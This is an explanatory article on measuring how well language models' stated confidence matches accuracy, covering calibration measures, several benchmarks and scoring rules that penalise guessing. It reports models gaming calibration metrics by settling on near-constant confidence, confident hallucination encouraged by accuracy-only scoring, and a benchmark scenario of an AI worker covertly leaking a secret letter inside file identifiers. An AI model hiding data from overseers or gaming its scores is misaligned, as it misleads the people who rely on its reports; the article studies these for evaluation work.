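AUROC = P(c of a correct answer > c of a wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

Seven correct and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. All of Model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Model B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 1, and the two are tied in 8. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 4) / 21 = 0.76.

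| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.040 | A |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.040 | A |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.154 | B |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.49 | B |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | B |

With so few errors, AUROC is unstable too. If Model B had assigned its one confident error a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.9, its AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.93. AUROC is undefined for a model that gets everything right or everything wrong, because there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare.

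Real models can come to behave like Model A. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a training run in which Qwen3-8B, an open model, earned a point for each correct answer and lost the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome. Its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not improve, so a benchmark that reported only ECE would have counted the run as a success. The penalty was the Brier score, so honest reporting would have earned the most. But the model started with nearly all its confidence figures at a few high values and rarely tried others, so training had little chance to reward them.

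### Bins, sample size and the noise floor

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Putting all ten of Model B's answers in a single bin gives an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.7, which lowers the ECE from 0.04 to 0.02. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 81% of the time. Each half is off by 0.18, but the bin as a whole has no gap between confidence and accuracy. Bin edges also matter because stated confidence tends to fall on round numbers. With ten equal-width bins, 0.9 lies on an edge, and the choice of which bin includes it can move a large share of the answers.

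Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, replaces bins with weighted averages. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages outcome minus confidence over all the answers, giving nearby answers more weight than distant ones. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages along the scale. As a result, a small change in a confidence figure changes the result only slightly. The width of the weighting still matters. For Model B, a narrow weighting gives 0.04, the same as two bins, and a very wide one gives 0.02, the same as one bin.

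Both versions are biased upward in small samples. Chance makes the accuracy in each bin a little too high or too low, and taking the absolute value counts both deviations as error. Seven answers can't be exactly 90% correct, so 0.04 is the lowest ECE Model B could have got with its confidence figures.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can show some ECE by chance. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that return probabilities over fixed answers instead of text, estimates how much by simulation. It keeps the model's confidence figures and redraws the outcomes at random, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.9 counts as correct in 90% of the draws. The average ECE over 200 redrawn samples is the noise floor, the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence figures on a test of that size. The measured ECE is then divided by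 this floor. A perfectly calibrated model has a ratio of 1 on average, but chance can push it to about 1.5.

The noise floor is 0.112 for Model A and 0.129 for Model B. Both models scored well below their floors, so the difference of 0.04 between them is no evidence that either is better calibrated. The floor becomes ten times lower with a hundred times as many answers. On 1,000 answers in the same proportions, Model B's floor would be 0.013, and an ECE of 0.04 would be about three times the floor. Using more bins raises the floor. For 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins, from 0.05 to 0.95, it is about 0.03. Two models that take the same test can therefore have different floors, and a model that always gives the same confidence has an advantage because all its answers fall in one bin.

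### Testing the measures against known probabilities

With real questions, nobody knows the true probability that an answer is right, so nobody can check how far an estimated calibration error is from the actual one. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic texts. A program draws the facts of a case, such as the strengths of a scientific paper, and a fixed rule decides the outcome, such as whether a conference accepts the paper. The program then writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. The true probability of acceptance given the memo is the total probability of the combinations of facts that fit the memo and lead to acceptance, divided by the total probability of all combinations that fit the memo.

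In another of the benchmark's three settings, an AI worker leaks a secret letter in half of all cases by writing it at a fixed position in a file's 16-letter identifier. Otherwise, the identifier's letters are random. Suppose the memo narrows the secret letter down to eight candidates, and the letter at that position is one of them. A leak always produces such a match, while a random identifier does so with probability 8/26. The probability of a leak is therefore 1 / (1 + 8/26) = 0.765.

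Known probabilities make it possible to score each reported figure directly. Dai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probability p and the reported probability q:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence equals the expected log loss of the report minus the expected log loss of the true probability, so it leaves out the uncertainty that no model could avoid. It is zero only when the report equals the true probability. Reporting 0.95 for the leak above would give a KL divergence of 0.20.

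The researchers also tested their calibration measure, multicalibration error, by scoring the true probabilities as if a model had reported them. Multicalibration error is the largest gap found across ten bins within many groups of cases, such as papers of the same type. The correct result is zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, and it moved closer to zero as the samples grew. They did not run this test on plain ECE, but it has the same bias because it also takes absolute values of noisy gaps.

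Checking calibration within groups exposes a model that always reports the same confidence. If Model A answered all five history questions correctly but only two of five chemistry questions, its constant confidence of 0.7 would be off by 0.3 in both subjects. In *ProbabilityBench*, a predictor that always gave the overall rate of the outcome had a much larger multicalibration error than a simple statistical model, even though such a predictor is well calibrated by the ordinary measure.

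KL also exposes such a predictor, and shows that some reported probabilities are worse than its constant guess. In the peer-review setting, conferences accept 24.1% of papers. Predicting this rate for every paper would give a KL of about 0.36, based on the entropies Dai and colleagues list. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, had a mean KL of 0.20 without example cases, but 0.41, worse than the constant, after it was given 50 with their outcomes. The effect of examples varied considerably between settings and between samples, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison with the constant. That comparison requires true probabilities, which ordinary benchmarks don't provide.

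### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark that publishes a calibration error is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed it with nearly 1,000 contributors and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The prompt requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference answer and extracts the confidence. If it finds none, it records 100%, so a wrong answer without a stated confidence counts as a fully confident error.

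In the first results, from 2025, five models answered between 2.7% and 8.5% of the questions correctly, with RMS calibration errors between 73 and 89 percentage points. These results partly reflect how the developers chose the questions. They tested each candidate question on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, and kept those that the models failed. This filter lowers a model's accuracy without lowering its confidence, so even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary exam questions would look overconfident on HLE. The filter does not fully explain the errors, because DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not used for filtering and still had calibration errors of 72 to 75 points.

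More recent figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which carries an update notice from September 2026, and from Wikipedia's article on the exam, which gives some of the same results by company. The table's last column is 100 minus the accuracy, which is the calibration error a model would have if it reported 100% confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
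|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Leaderboard, second place | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Leaderboard, first place | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

Calibration errors have fallen since 2025, but much of the fall comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a calibration error of 51 and GPT-4o has one of 89, yet each is close to the error the model would have if it always reported full confidence. The second-placed model is the exception, with an error of 20 where constant full confidence would give 54. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, has an accuracy of 46.1% and no published calibration error.

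Differences of this size are too large to be sampling noise. With 2,500 answers divided into 25 equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average RMS error of at most 5 points. Mistakes in the answer key could matter more. A pre-release audit estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers. If all of those reference answers were wrong, a model that knew every true answer and was certain of it would have a calibration error of about 15 points. The developers now maintain a separate version, HLE-Rolling, with corrections and some harder questions.

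### What a calibration error can show

Scale Labs treats high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination, meaning confident false statements. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) object that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. They give the extreme example of a model that always states 0% confidence, which has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and the maximum error of 100% if they are all right, even though it never hallucinates in the second case.

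Switching to the Brier score would not help, because it also gives the first model a perfect 0 and the second the worst possible 1. All of these measures score the confidence attached to an answer, not the answer. The first model's confidence is faultless, since a program that rejected everything below 50% would let through none of the false answers. Kalai and colleagues reply that many applications should withhold low-confidence answers, particularly when users ignore warnings. Their argument is a reason to measure abstention separately and to read the calibration error alongside accuracy, as the HLE leaderboard allows.

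For the five models in HLE's first results, accuracy is also enough to determine the direction of the calibration error. The square of the RMS calibration error is an average of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, and bins in which a model is underconfident can contribute at most the model's overall accuracy to that average. For GPT-4o this limit is 0.027, while the average is 0.89², or 0.79. Nearly all of its error must therefore be overconfidence, and the second extreme case cannot apply. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the limit is 0.46 and the average is only 0.26, so an underconfident model could in principle have the same published accuracy and calibration error. As accuracy on HLE rises, readers will need the average confidence or a reliability diagram to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

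## How test questions are designed to expose misplaced confidence

The choice of questions partly determines whether a model looks overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average confidence of 81% on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but got 42% of them right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, its average confidence was 84% and it got 98% right. A benchmark made only of the puzzles would show severe overconfidence, and one made only of the reading questions would show underconfidence.

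A test that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails also gives little information about how its confidence varies. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 15.7% and an ECE of 0.783 for stated confidence. A model with the same accuracy that stated 94% every time would get the same ECE, and on an easier test where its accuracy was 94%, its ECE would be 0. A model with 98% accuracy on 200 questions makes only four errors, too few to show whether its confidence drops when it is wrong. All eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested scored at least 91% on a set of science questions, and their ECEs there ranged only from 0.03 to 0.15. On the logic puzzles, accuracy ranged from 29% to 97% and ECE from 0.01 to 0.57.

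### Separating kinds of ignorance

A model can be wrong because it slipped in a calculation, because it misremembers a text, or because it never had the information. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, test these cases separately. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private four-option questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
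- High-precision mathematics. One question asks for the third decimal digit of √867, multiplied by √456 and rounded. Since √867 is 29.4448…, the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. A model that first rounds to 29.445 would use 5 and get 107.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a *Harry Potter* book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

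Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 means a random guess. Someone who guesses at random and reports 25% is right a quarter of the time and has an expected Brier score of

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.141 + 0.047 = 0.1875.

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than this baseline. That doesn't make all five worse calibrated than a guesser, because the Brier score includes the uncertainty term a(1 − a), which is higher at an accuracy of 60% than at 25%. The last column of the table therefore gives the score each model would have got by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

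| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

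Of the five models below the human tester in the table, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than constant confidence. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its answers in the higher range were often wrong.

The overall score hides differences between the question categories. The mathematics was easy for nearly every model, so those 50 questions do little to separate the good models. Miscalibration was worst on the unknowable questions, where the best models were underconfident. They reported 25% confidence but picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this safer than overconfidence in most uses. The underconfidence may also mean that the questions are not fully unknowable, since some kiosk colours are more common than others. And because the prompt gives 25 as the figure for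 a guess, the models may have followed the instruction without estimating their chances.

The comparison with people is based on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The gap between 0.103 and 0.105 is too small to be meaningful, because the two best models' scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012. The volunteer's accuracy is also uncertain, because the four category results (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, but the paper gives 70.5% overall.

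### Graded difficulty

ConfidenceBench changes the subject along with the difficulty, whereas LifeEval, a test built by Michael and colleagues, changes only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks the model to guess the age at death. The model must also state the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the question gets easier as that margin widens.

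LifeEval uses US life tables to calculate the true probability that a person will die within a given margin of the age a model guesses. For each age within the margin, it multiplies the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then adds the results. To use invented rates, suppose a model guesses that a man of 80 will die at 85, with a margin of one year. If 66% of such men reach 84 and 10% of those die at that age, 84 contributes 0.066. With death rates of 11% at 85 and 12% at 86, those ages contribute 0.065 and 0.063, so the guess has a probability of about 0.19. LifeEval can therefore check each confidence figure against a true probability, as *ProbabilityBench* does.

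With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and have known about it in people since the 1970s.

The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Suppose a model answers 10% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones correctly, but its confidence moves only half as far from 50%, to 30% and 70%. It is then overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones. Its average confidence equals its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each, but a test with more hard questions would make it look overconfident. The overall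 gap that Michael and colleagues found across their six question sets, 88% confidence against 79% accuracy, therefore depends on their mix of hard and easy questions.

The slope of overconfidence against difficulty measures how far a model's confidence fails to follow the difficulty of the questions. A slope of 0 means confidence fully follows difficulty, and 1 means it doesn't respond at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with an average confidence of 80%. The five models sold as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17 and an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, while the six chat models had an average slope of 0.73 and an average ECE of 0.150.

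Memory could explain part of this difference, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in all 8,261 responses, and it found strong signs of exact table values in 22% of them. The share was 71% or more for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but below 1% for the two Claude reasoning models. On the 692 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with no such signs, the slope was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o on a similar subset. Reasoning models therefore seem to have an advantage on this task that memory doesn't fully explain, but the two groups also differ in model size and age, and the chat group includes a model with only 8 billion parameters.

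### Clues revealed one at a time

A test can also vary the difficulty within a single question. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) has 243 trivia questions in the style of a quiz tournament. Each gives at least five sentences of clues to one answer, ordered from obscure to easy. Teams press a buzzer to interrupt and answer. In one example, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong early one loses 5. A well-calibrated team waits until it probably knows the answer, then buzzes immediately.

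Experienced writers wrote the clues using software that showed GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence, and they revised any early clue that let the model answer correctly. Sung and colleagues then held 93 matches among 17 human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B), collecting 1,749 data points on when each side buzzed and whether it was right. In one question about Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed early and answered "Rodin statues", while the human team waited and answered correctly.

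To separate calibration from knowledge, Sung and colleagues also asked fifteen players to guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. On most questions, players whose guess was right would buzz more than half the time, whereas the models did so less than 45% of the time. The models were also usually more likely to buzz when wrong. However, the researchers decided when each model buzzed by setting a threshold on its token-based confidence, which they chose from human play on older questions that weren't written to fool models. A threshold that suits ordinary questions will make a model buzz too early on deceptive ones, so the threshold may have caused some of the errors.

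Their score, CalScore, compares confidence with what people know at each clue:

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here c is the model's confidence, g is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and h is the proportion of human buzzes up to that clue that were correct. The function r rescales the average to between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model guesses wrongly with confidence 0.8 when h is 0, wrongly with 0.6 when h is 0.2, and correctly with 0.9 when h is 0.7. The three products are −0.80, −0.48 and 0.27, which average −0.34. If r(x) = (x + 1)/2, the CalScore is 0.67. The first error counts most because no person could yet have corrected it.

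CalScore helps find questions on which a model could mislead people, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Like the plain distance between confidence and outcome, it rewards a model for claiming 100% confidence whenever its guess is more likely right than wrong. All six models tested did worse on CalScore than on a version without the human weighting, and the researchers take this as a sign that other measures miss errors. The weighting alone could cause the difference, because models mostly answer correctly on the last clues, when many people have already answered, and the weighting therefore discounts correct answers most. GRACE's results are also limited to models from 2023 and 2024.

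### Events after training

Models cannot remember the outcomes of events that happened after their training ended, so *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests them on such events. Its benchmark, KalshiBench, takes questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. Five models answered 300 questions that resolved after 1 October 2025. Nel reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with very long reasoning, and concludes that reasoning harms calibration.

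This conclusion probably comes from a misunderstanding of the prompt. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50, so it evidently stated its confidence in its own answer. The scoring then treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". Claude Opus 4.5 answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 figures below 50, as the prompt required. The ECE ranking therefore partly measures which models followed the instruction.

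Nel's average confidence figures avoid the problem by counting an answer of 5% as 95% confidence in "no". By this measure, all five models were overconfident, by 5 points (Claude Opus 4.5) to 16 points (Qwen3-235B), with GPT-5.2 at 15.

Newer models do better, at least when they can search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The models could search 20 million archived news pages and web pages that a reviewing model had checked for later information. GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of 0.173 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.181, while always forecasting the overall rate of "yes" would give 0.236. Their calibration differed more, with ECEs of 0.058 and 0.110. On a test of this size, a perfectly calibrated model with forecasts spread evenly over the ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance,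 so GPT-6 Astra's result is compatible with perfect calibration. Searching lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models.

Each model forecast each question only once per setting, but forecasts can change a lot between runs. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether cancer drug trials would be completed. Most models' forecasts moved by about 2 points between runs, but DeepSeek's jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials in a repeated subset.

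### Keeping answers out of training data

A model that has memorised an answer tends to be both right and confident, so contamination can make its calibration look better than it is on new questions. Asking about recent events reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that companies' stated training cutoffs are unreliable. When they told GPT-4o that its cutoff was a month later than the official one, it described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in that extra month, though it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. The paper recommends a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the events. KalshiBench has no such gap, because its questions begin at the latest cutoff among the models it tests.

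Selecting only questions whose answers are already known can also reveal those answers. If a test in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a model that knows the date of the test can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. Searches can also leak answers, because web pages change after their stated publication date. Wang and colleagues used a model to review pages, and it withheld 16% of those it checked for this reason. Their questions will still expire once companies train models on text from after July 2026, so they built software to produce new sets for later dates.

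Private questions stay useful longer, but outsiders can't check them. One author wrote all 200 ConfidenceBench questions, and nobody else can check whether the "unknowable" ones contain hints. The questions also aren't fully secret when the models run on company servers, because testing them required ffrench-Constant and colleagues to send the questions to those servers in about 9,000 requests.

Unsolved problems avoid both difficulties because there is no answer to memorise or hide. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its average estimate for 87 of them was 62%, but it resolved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have given. The AUROC was about 0.71, so the estimates could still help to decide which problems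 to try first. However, the AUROC is very uncertain because it rests on nine successes, some from linked problems.

### Where the designs agree and differ

Models are overconfident on hard questions in LifeEval, GRACE and the conjectures, but not on ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, suggests why. The models rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings were barely related to their success. It is easier to tell that a question about a kiosk in Madrid is unanswerable than that a trivia clue is misleading.

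Forecasts can also be too low. All four models in the cancer trial study gave average probabilities of completion between 66% and 71%, while 75% of the trials finished. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave probabilities that were too low and scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Such results don't show that a model doubts its own answers, because a forecast that is too low can also be an overconfident prediction of "no". For example, a forecast of 10% for events that happen 30% of the time implies 90% confidence in "no", which is correct only 70% of the time.

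Newer models are often better calibrated, though not on every test. On ConfidenceBench, the Brier score improved from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the ECE from 0.124 to 0.069. Li, Li and Cong (2026) compared the same two models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, using about 1,500 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without search. Opus 4.6 had a slightly worse Brier score on these questions (0.192 against 0.183). Three of the four Claude models in the study had training cutoffs later than the earliest events in the set, so memory could have affected the comparison, but that would normally favour the newer model.

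Greater size seems to help weaker models most. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B had a Brier score 0.024 lower than the 7B version, while the larger Claude Opus models did no better than Claude Sonnet. On ConfidenceBench, larger Claude and Gemini models beat smaller ones of the same generation. But GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) had better average scores than the full GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting (0.141).

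The clearest evidence on longer reasoning comes from running one model at several effort settings. GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. GPT-5.4's results on visual tasks in *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) were similar, improving slightly before levelling off between medium and high effort.

Two studies asked models for a range likely to contain an unknown number. More reasoning generally improved these ranges in *QuantSightBench* (2026), though hardly at all for GPT-5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no consistent effect of reasoning. In that study, the ranges were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so at most 44% of the time.

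Reasoning can make calibration worse. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence before and after solving logic problems. Its ECE rose from 0.341 before to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

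## How a score can give credit for not answering

Plain accuracy gives 0 points for both abstentions and wrong answers, so even a poor guess raises the expected score. If 60% of the messages that read only "Please help" concern billing, guessing "billing" earns the message sorter 0.6 points on average. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01. Kalai and colleagues prove in their April 2026 *Nature* article that if a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the ones that guess.

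### Guessing on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The OpenAI team kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong and a second person independently arrived at the reference answer. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the results show abstentions separately. The grader counts a wrong answer as incorrect even if the response adds "I'm not sure".

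Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on the whole set. The last two columns of the table show the score per 100 questions, first with no penalty for errors and then with one point deducted for each error.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score, errors free | Score, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

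o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. For every 100 questions, it gives 4.6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones, so GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than 0.08 points. With a penalty of one point, both models score below 0, the score for declining every question.

### The penalty threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct should give it only if the expected score is above 0:

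p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. To set a particular threshold, the test designer uses L = t / (1 − t). In an earlier example, the sorter had a confidence of 0.64 that a message about an unknown charge belonged under "billing". If that figure is right, the best choice depends on the penalty:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for "billing" | Better choice |
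|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.44 | abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.60 | abstain |

A reward for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from each of these scores and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the scores for L = 3.

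A model's total score is positive only if the share of attempted questions it answers correctly is above the threshold t. At L = 9, that share must be above 90%, which no model reached when Wei and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA in 2024.

The test, not the model, has to set the confidence threshold. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes a penalty of c / (1 − c) for a wrong answer, where c is the confidence the model outputs. Taken literally, this rule would reward a model for always stating a confidence of 0, since its errors would then carry no penalty and its correct answers would still earn a full point.

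Wei and colleagues used a different summary, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among attempted questions. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n abstentions,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

The F-score also sets a threshold for answering, but that threshold depends on the model's own score. Answering one more question raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is above F/2. GPT-5-mini's F-score in the table above is 0.23, so it would gain from any guess with more than a 12% chance of being right. The threshold is lowest for the models with the lowest scores, so they have the most to gain from guessing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of this flaw. They note that a model at least 50% sure of an answer should always give it, and they suggest adding a fixed penalty to fix this.

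The F-score is still in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a 1,000-question version of the test, with wrong labels and duplicates removed. *Thomson* (2026) includes that version among its tests and describes abstention under the F-score as "neither free nor fatal". However, the formula gives a weak model little credit for abstaining.

### Stating the penalty in the question

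If the penalty exists only in the scoring program, a model that is 60% confident in an answer has no basis for choosing whether to give it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, questions that include their own scoring rule. The rule might be that abstaining earns 75% credit, or that only correct answers count and the model should make its best guess.

When Kalai and colleagues used the second kind of rubric, which told both small models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate before because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. It also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Without the rubric, it was right on 43% of the questions it attempted. With the rubric, it answered another 62% of the test, but its accuracy over the whole test rose by only 5.8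 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had first declined.

The main experiment in the *Nature* article tests whether a developer would adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the software returns the first one, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues tried this check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the notes that come with the code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

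| | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Rubric, L = 0 | Rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy. The check lowers it for every model, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject the check. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which the check cut from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Per 100 questions, the model gave 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer correct ones, so the check raises its score if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty is enough.

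With the rubric, the check improved the score at every penalty the researchers tried (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). At L = 0, where abstaining gains nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining when they disagreed, so the improvement there shows the value of a second attempt, not of abstention. At L = 1, the check helped even without the rubric, so a penalty in the scoring is enough to make it worthwhile. The rubric also lets one system guess when guessing helps its score and abstain when it doesn't.

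Telling models the scoring rubric also separates what they know from how willing they are to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on ordinary accuracy but by only 4 when both were told to guess, because Opus had declined to answer about a third of the questions without that instruction.

At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. With one exception, models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, when it should have attempted only those with a better than 75% chance of being right. This is strong evidence of overconfidence on SimpleQA, but it covers one set of difficult trivia questions, with each model on its default settings, and Kalai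 and colleagues don't present it as a controlled comparison of the four models.

### Risk-coverage curves

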